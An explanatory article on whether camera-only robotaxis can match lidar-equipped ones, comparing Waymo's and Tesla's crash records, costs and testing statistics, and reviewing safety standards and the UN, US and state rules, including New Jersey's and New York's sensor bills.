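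Training on data from a large fleet can help software interpret faint evidence in camera images, but it cannot make up for light the camera never received. A carmaker that put lidar in ordinary cars could also collect lidar data on a similar scale, and Chinese carmakers have begun installing it.

### What lidar costs

According to 试驾备忘录, lidar units in China now cost from around one thousand to a few thousand yuan (roughly $140 and up), and some cars priced at about 100,000 yuan carry them. Some Chinese carmakers have moved away from lidar, including XPeng, which launched its P7+ saloon in 2024 with radar but no lidar. Both kinds of car rely on a supervising driver, so neither shows what a driverless car needs.

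Even a cheap sensor is a noticeable expense for a company that sells millions of cars. MundoNow reports that Tesla delivered 486,532 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net profit of $787 million. A $500 lidar in every car would have cost about $243 million, nearly a third of that profit, if Tesla had not raised its prices.

A taxi spreads the cost of extra sensors over far more miles than a private car does. Electrek has heard that Waymo is close to a total cost of about $60,000 per car, including sensors and computers, and estimates that a Tesla costs about $20,000 less. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, or 50,000 miles each a year. Over five years, an extra $20,000 adds 8 cents a mile for a Waymo car and 31 cents a mile for a private car driven 13,000 miles a year.

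The cost argument for using cameras alone is much stronger for private cars than for robotaxis. Tesla could add lidar only to its taxis, but their sensors would then differ from those on the millions of cars that supply its training data.

Waymo has also cut costs by using fewer sensors. Its newest cars have 16 fewer cameras and one fewer lidar than the previous generation, according to SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?*, but they still carry all three kinds of sensor.

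### Dolgov's safety ceiling

Dolgov's objection to cameras is that with "weak sensing" the safety curve "flattens out way too early" for a car that has to be much safer than a human driver. Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines, and Dolgov said each extra nine takes roughly ten times as much effort as the one before. A company that picks the technology with the fastest early progress may stop improving before its product is safe enough.

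A simple model shows why early progress is weak evidence about such a ceiling. Suppose a car's dangerous failures come from software mistakes, which engineers can keep reducing, and from hazards its sensors recorded too poorly for any software to find. The table uses invented numbers to compare a car with 1 sensing failure per million miles and one with 0.1.

| Software failures per million miles | Total, with 1 sensing failure | Total, with 0.1 sensing failures |
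|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the two cars are almost equally safe, so a cheaper car that improves faster looks like the better choice. In the last row, one car has more than five times as many failures as the other.

The argument depends on how often sensing fails in a camera-only car, and Dolgov gave no figure for this. If the rate is 0.01 failures per million miles, cameras are good enough for any service now running. The rate also depends on how the car is operated, because a car that slows down or stays parked in fog has fewer sensing failures. Tesla did something similar when it closed its taxi service at night.

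Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that in training, the company's models saw far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. The article gives no figures and notes that Waymo's experience "doesn't settle the debate" because AI is advancing quickly. The result also depends on how Waymo removed the sensors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, detectors trained with lidar scored almost zero without it, while a detector designed for cameras alone scored 32.6. A fair comparison needs a network built and trained for cameras alone from the start.

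### Waymo's crash record

Waymo calculates that, over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be about 74%.

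The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and events that were not real crashes, then used the damage and injuries to judge which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers (Carrier Management, 2026). Because the count is only 64, random variation makes the 68% figure uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

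| City | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Waymo's result | IIHS result, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All cities studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

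The two studies' results differ most for San Francisco, apart from Austin, where the IIHS sample was small. This is partly because the institute included crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period. Waymo's own injury rate varies little between cities, but the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. Both studies still find a large advantage overall, and the institute used its own judgement about which crashes to count.

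Many of Waymo's remaining crashes have little to do with its sensors. About half of its injury crashes (88) were front-to-rear. The institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Other drivers therefore probably caused most of those 88 crashes, and another lidar would not have prevented them.

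### Tesla's crash record

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter, but it has grown quickly. In July 2026 the company reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total reached one million in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and 3.1 million by 18 October. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, which may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). If that total excludes supervised driving, the fleet drove about 170,000 miles a day after 25 October, more than twice its pace in the week before.

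Tesla's early robotaxi crash figures looked bad, with an estimated one crash every 57,000 miles over about 800,000 miles with safety monitors aboard (Fortune, 2026). But the count includes cars that backed into a pole or another fixed object at 1 or 2 miles an hour, which human drivers rarely report. Later reports have the same problem. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the federal data, 24 of them without a monitor, over nearly 2 million driverless miles to September. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

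Tesla's safety report lists no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, including 862,000 miles at night and 113,000 in rain. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. However, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, the injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla describes one crash it excluded from the count, in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital.

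Waymo's rule would include that crash. One injury crash in 3.1 million miles is a rate of 0.32 per million, but with a single event the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.8. Waymo's rate in Austin, where Tesla drove two thirds of its miles, is 0.52, so Tesla's taxis could be safer than Waymo's or more than three times as dangerous. Even 1.8 is below Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, 3.25, although human drivers probably have a lower rate than that on Tesla's slower routes.

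Tesla's record so far does not show the safety ceiling that Electrek infers from it, but it is too short to rule one out. Waymo's benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 3.1 million miles.

Two of Tesla's minor crashes do raise questions about perception. One Cybercab drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park, and another drove over a raised concrete edge and down a kerb, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, a partly AI-written article. A lidar could have measured the height of the edge, but it would have been less useful for the pothole because still water reflects little laser light back to the sensor. It is unclear from the reports whether the cars failed to detect these obstacles or detected but misjudged them.

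### Why the records do not settle the question

The sensors are only one of many differences between the two services.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars in the newest cars | Cameras only |
| Maps | Detailed map of each service area | Software that does not depend on such a map |
| Software | Large learned models, with a separate check on each path | One network from camera data to steering |
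| Roads | City streets, and freeways until November 2026 | Mostly slow streets, no highways |
| Hours | Day and night | Day and night only since November 2026 |
| Remote staff | Advise the car | Can also drive the car |
| Injury crashes counted | Any with contact to the Waymo | Only those in which the Tesla made first contact |

Some of these differences favour Tesla and others favour Waymo. Slow streets reduce Tesla's injuries, and the missing night hours removed some of the conditions in which cameras work worst. Remote driving counts against Tesla in the crash reports, where Motorhead found five crashes in which a person was driving the Tesla remotely. None of the more than 2,700 reports by Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes such a case. Waymo's detailed maps and greater experience of driverless service could explain part of its lead even if its lidars contributed nothing.

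The companies also disclose different amounts of information. Until 2026, Tesla asked the regulator to withhold parts of its robotaxi crash reports, according to Engadget, and it still withholds the descriptions of crashes by Cybercabs with test drivers. The insurers' institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Crash counts also don't show what caused each crash. To determine whether the sensors were at fault, investigators would need the recordings from each crash and would have to check whether lidar or radar could have detected the hazard in time.

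### A trial that would isolate the sensors

A direct trial would compare driving with cameras alone to driving with all the sensors, using one company's cars with the same maps, remote staff and path checks. Engineers would train a separate driving system for each setup, with equal time and computing power. Each day, the company would randomly assign one of the systems to each car, on the same streets and at the same hours. People who did not know which system was driving would classify the crashes.

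The trial needs more miles to detect a smaller difference in crash rates. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), each group needs about 7.84 × (a + b)/(a − b)² million miles, where a and b are the two crash rates per million miles. If cars with the full set of sensors have Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and camera-only cars crash twice as often, each group needs about 35 million miles. If camera-only cars crash 50% more often, each group needs about 120 million miles, or 240 million in total. Waymo drives that far in about 14 months, so the trial is possible, but it would put passengers in cars that the company believes are less safe.

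A safer test lets the full system drive while the camera-only system runs alongside without controlling the car. Both systems then encounter the same pedestrians in the same light. At the earlier guess of ten relevant pedestrians a mile, a million miles would include 10 million pedestrians, and a system that missed one in 150,000 would miss about 67. Waymo's fleet drives a million miles in about two days. Reviewers could check each disagreement between the systems against recordings from moments later, when the car was closer and the view clearer.

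This test would measure missed detections but not crashes, so engineers would have to simulate what the camera system would have done next. It would also undercount people whom both systems missed. Fog, glare and dark animals may be too rare in normal service to study this way, and a test track with dummies placed in random order would give quicker answers.

Neither version would test Tesla's argument about its fleet, because both give the two systems equal training. Testing it would require training the camera system on Tesla's billions of miles and the other on Waymo's much smaller collection. The result would show which company's approach works better, but any difference could come from the data as easily as from the sensors.

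## How is perception judged safe enough for public roads?

Before a driverless car carries passengers, its maker or a regulator has to decide that it perceives the road well enough. Deadly crashes are too rare for crash records to settle this in advance. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Companies and regulators therefore also rely on simulation, staged tests and written safety arguments, and some lawmakers want to require particular sensors.

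### How many miles are enough?

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the probability that it drives N miles without a death is e^(−rN). That probability falls to 5% when rN reaches about 3, so after N miles without a death, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N. To show that its cars are no deadlier than the US average, a company needs about 272 million miles without a death, or more miles if any deaths occur.

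| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 431 million | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 572 million | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 705 million | 3.5 years |

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough to prove their safety, so test driving alone could not do it before cars went on sale. RAND's figure was 275 million miles, based on a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

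Waymo's fleet now drives the distance in the first row of the table in about 17 months. Its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 almost match that distance, but the row applies only if nobody has died in a crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. Waymo's own figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company gathered this evidence while already running a taxi service, so the record can help confirm that the launch was safe but could not have justified the launch beforehand.

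The number of miles required also depends on the benchmark. NHTSA's estimate for the first three months of 2026, in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, which would raise the first row to 303 million miles. That average includes drunk drivers and fast rural roads. If careful drivers on a robotaxi's streets cause deaths half as often, the company needs twice as many miles to show that its cars match them.

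Crash records also reflect the performance of the whole car, including its brakes and planning software. Engineers can apply the 3/N rule to perception alone by counting missed pedestrians. To show that a system misses fewer than one relevant pedestrian in 150,000, the rough target suggested earlier, they need about 450,000 encounters without a miss. At ten pedestrians a mile, that takes only 45,000 miles. But if 1% of the encounters happen in heavy rain after dark, showing the same for those conditions takes 4.5 million miles. Someone also has to check each encounter against later recordings.

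### When the software or sensors change

The 3/N rule assumes the car stays the same. Suppose a company drives 50 million miles a quarter and releases new software every month. Each version drives about 17 million miles, and if nobody dies, the rule gives only an upper limit of 18 deaths per 100 million miles, about 16 times the US average.

Engineers usually argue that a change is small enough for miles driven before it to count. This is often reasonable, but Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a change to their prediction software. Such problems show up sooner in injuries than in deaths. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a version would have about 11 in its month of driving, and one twice as dangerous would have about 22.

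Old driving data is less useful after a change of sensors than after a change of software. Engineers can run new software on old recordings, but recordings from the old cameras do not show what the new ones would have captured. They can fit both sets of sensors to one car and compare them, but this requires new driving.

Near misses can give an earlier warning than crashes because they happen more often. Researchers tested how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving, using recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The European Commission presented the research in October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These measures can miss perception failures,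 because a car that never detects a pedestrian cannot record a near miss with that pedestrian.

### Simulation, staged tests and rare situations

Engineers can use simulation to estimate the risk from a rare situation without waiting for it to happen on the road. They multiply how often the situation arises by how often the simulated car fails in it. Suppose a child runs out between parked vans once in 100,000 miles, and the car hits the child in 1% of the simulated versions of that situation. That situation adds 0.1 collisions per million miles. Adding up the rates for many situations gives an estimate for the whole car, but leaves out any situation nobody thought to include.

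To test perception, a simulator has to produce realistic camera images, lidar points and radar echoes, as well as traffic that reacts to the car. Some simulators skip the sensors and give the planning software a perfect list of objects, so a car can pass thousands of these tests and still fail to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat. Simulated sensor data can also be misleading, and results in artificial fog in particular have been a poor guide to results in real fog. If clean artificial images lead to an estimate that the car would hit a child in 1% of cases, and the real figure is 3%, the test underestimates the risk by a factor of three.

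Software must also judge the results, since people can't watch tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo has built an AI "Critic" to look for unsafe or illegal driving on the road and in simulation, because otherwise its driving software could end up evaluating its own performance. If the Critic relies on the same detections as the car, it may miss the same pedestrians the car misses.

Track tests expose real sensors to real light, and engineers can repeat a scene such as a dummy placed between two vans at dusk. But they can't repeat it often enough to measure a low failure rate. Sixty runs without a miss show only that the car misses fewer than 5% of such dummies, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs without a miss. Track tests are more useful for checking the simulator. If the real car detects the dummy at 30 metres and the simulated car detects it at 45 metres, the simulated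 results for that scene are too optimistic.

Libraries of rare situations supply scenes for both kinds of test. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), rely on a set of traffic scenarios. In September 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles set up a group to exchange information about scenarios. A library loses much of its value as a test if companies train their software on it, so assessors need to keep some scenes secret.

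### Three standards

Engineers have three main standards for turning this evidence into a judgement. None of them requires a particular number or type of sensor.

ISO 26262 covers faults. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could prevent it. They use these ratings to assign the hazard to one of four classes, from A to D. In class D, the strictest, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. The standard lets designers split a demanding requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each built to a lower class. This can be a reason to add a second sensor, but designers can also meet the requirement with one very reliable part.

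ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by performance limitations. Engineers identify conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from them, and test for any they have missed. If low sun blinds a car's cameras, the company could add radar, improve the software or keep its cars parked at sunset. The company sets its own limit for acceptable risk and has to justify it.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, covers the safety case, a written argument that the car is safe enough. A safety case breaks that claim into smaller ones, such as that the car detects pedestrians at dusk in time to stop, and gives evidence for each. The evidence for this example could include track tests, simulations and an argument that the simulator is realistic. The company also needs a measurement that would reveal if the claim stopped being true on the road, such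 as how late the car detects people after sunset. UL 4600 lists the subjects a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no numerical pass mark.

A company that writes its own safety case can leave out unfavorable evidence. The Trucker reports that Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Driver Association, raised this objection to a bill in the US Congress in March 2026. Spencer argued that the bill would allow 80,000-pound driverless trucks based on "the unverified assertions of companies with a vested financial interest". An independent assessor would help if they see the raw test results.

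### Does any rule require more than one kind of sensor?

None of the main national and international rules requires a second kind of sensor. The most important new rules come from the United Nations. Its vehicle-standards forum adopted the same technical rules under two agreements on 24 June 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the rules accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which requires each country to write the rules into its own law.

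The 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

The UN rules require a driverless system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (WAM, *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, provide evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, and keep monitoring the system after launch. The draft rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe-autonomy research at Warwick Manufacturing Group, calls the approach "technology neutral" in the University of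 Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

A proposed amendment of 10 June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, with redundancy as one option alongside fallback operation, diverse systems and switching off automated driving. A camera-only car could therefore win approval if its maker showed that it copes with glare and failed cameras. Under the 1958 agreement, one country's approval of such a car would also carry weight in the other participating countries.

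The UN's next rule changes may affect Tesla's software more than its sensors. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need special requirements, because investigators may struggle to find out why such a system crashed.

China helped draft the UN rules and is preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the national standards will be more detailed than the UN text and will strengthen user training. The announcement does not mention any required type of sensor.

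The United States has no federal performance standard for driverless systems. NHTSA is collecting comments from July 2026 to July 2027 for an update of its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing and roadworks. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal safety standards and override state laws on automated vehicles. A House panel advanced it in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). If Congress passed it in that form, it could override a state's sensor requirement.

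California regulates where and how self-driving cars drive. Under the state's 2026 rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict part of a service without stopping all of it, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways in November. A separate proposal, Senate Bill 1246, covers remote staff, emergency procedures, manual overrides and data, according to the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

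### The New Jersey and New York bills

Bills in two states would require driverless vehicles to have more than cameras. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would set up a three-year trial in which each vehicle would need "a camera system and two distinct sensing modalities". If the cameras failed, the other two would have to detect and track obstacles so that the car could stop safely. Tesla's current cars would not meet this requirement. The bill does not name the other two sensor types, but lidar and radar are the obvious choices.

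New Jersey's robotaxi bill has not passed. It was still with the Senate's budget committee in November 2026, according to Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types*.

Two New York bills include a similar requirement in their definitions of a fully autonomous vehicle. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2025) would apply statewide, while the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026) would allow driverless operation only in Albany and Rensselaer counties and would expire in July 2028. A camera-only car would not meet either definition, so neither bill would allow it to drive without a human.

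The New Jersey and New York bills refer to a "failure" of the camera system, which clearly covers a broken camera but may not cover a working camera blinded by low sun, the more common worry about camera-only cars. The bills also set no detection distance or maximum miss rate for the extra sensors, so a short-range sensor might pass inspection and still be of little use at 70 miles an hour.

New Jersey's bill also contains a mileage test. Before driving without a human, a car model must cover 50,000 miles on the state's roads with a driver at the wheel and no at-fault major incident. This is weak evidence about crashes. If "major incident" means an injury crash, a car with five times the human rate of 3.77 per million miles would have about a 39% chance of passing, even if the supervising driver never intervened. The same miles could provide much better evidence about perception. At ten pedestrians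 a mile, they would include half a million encounters, enough to test for a miss rate of 1 in 150,000 if someone checked the recordings, which the bill does not specifically require.

### Should the law prescribe sensors or results?

Senator Andrew Zwicker, the physicist who sponsors the New Jersey bill, doubts that cameras and software can yet handle everything a human driver can, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who did much of the work on UL 4600, said that a car needs lidar to drive around the clock on most of the state's public roads "today". His view is compatible with a standard that lets companies choose their sensors, since they would still have to show that their choice works.

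The practical argument for requiring specific sensors is that an inspector can check for them in minutes, before the car is driven. Measuring the death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and evaluating a safety case takes expertise that a state transport department may lack. A minimum sensor requirement also protects the public if a company overestimates its own software.

Tesla has lobbied against the New Jersey bill and emailed customers there to ask them to oppose it. According to Darth Sahara's *Нью-Джерси может запретить работу беспилотников Tesla из-за требований к сенсорам* (2026), Tesla objects that the bill would ban its technology and that better AI reduces the need for extra sensors. The wider argument for prescribing results rather than designs is that lawmakers cannot foresee which designs will be best. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made this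 case against California's bill in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026). In *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech* (InsideEVs), DeMattia also raises the risk that a rigid law could slow progress.

Waymo calls several kinds of sensor "indispensable", but an industry group that represents it has pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state laws such as New Jersey's.

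Requiring particular sensors is a poor guarantee of safety by itself. Waymo's cars would meet the New Jersey requirement but have driven into closed lanes, and some research detectors that use two kinds of sensor perform far worse when they lose one. Requiring only results is also weak if nobody can measure them before launch. If cameras alone proved good enough, the expiry dates in New Jersey's trial and the New York Assembly bill would limit the harm from requiring other sensors.

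A regulator could also test the ability these bills describe. On a closed track, an examiner could cover a moving car's cameras, place a dummy in its path, and check that the car stops in time. The examiner could then repeat the test with the cameras uncovered and facing a low sun. A car with lidar and radar would fail if it couldn't use them properly, and a camera-only car would need some other way to pass with its cameras covered.
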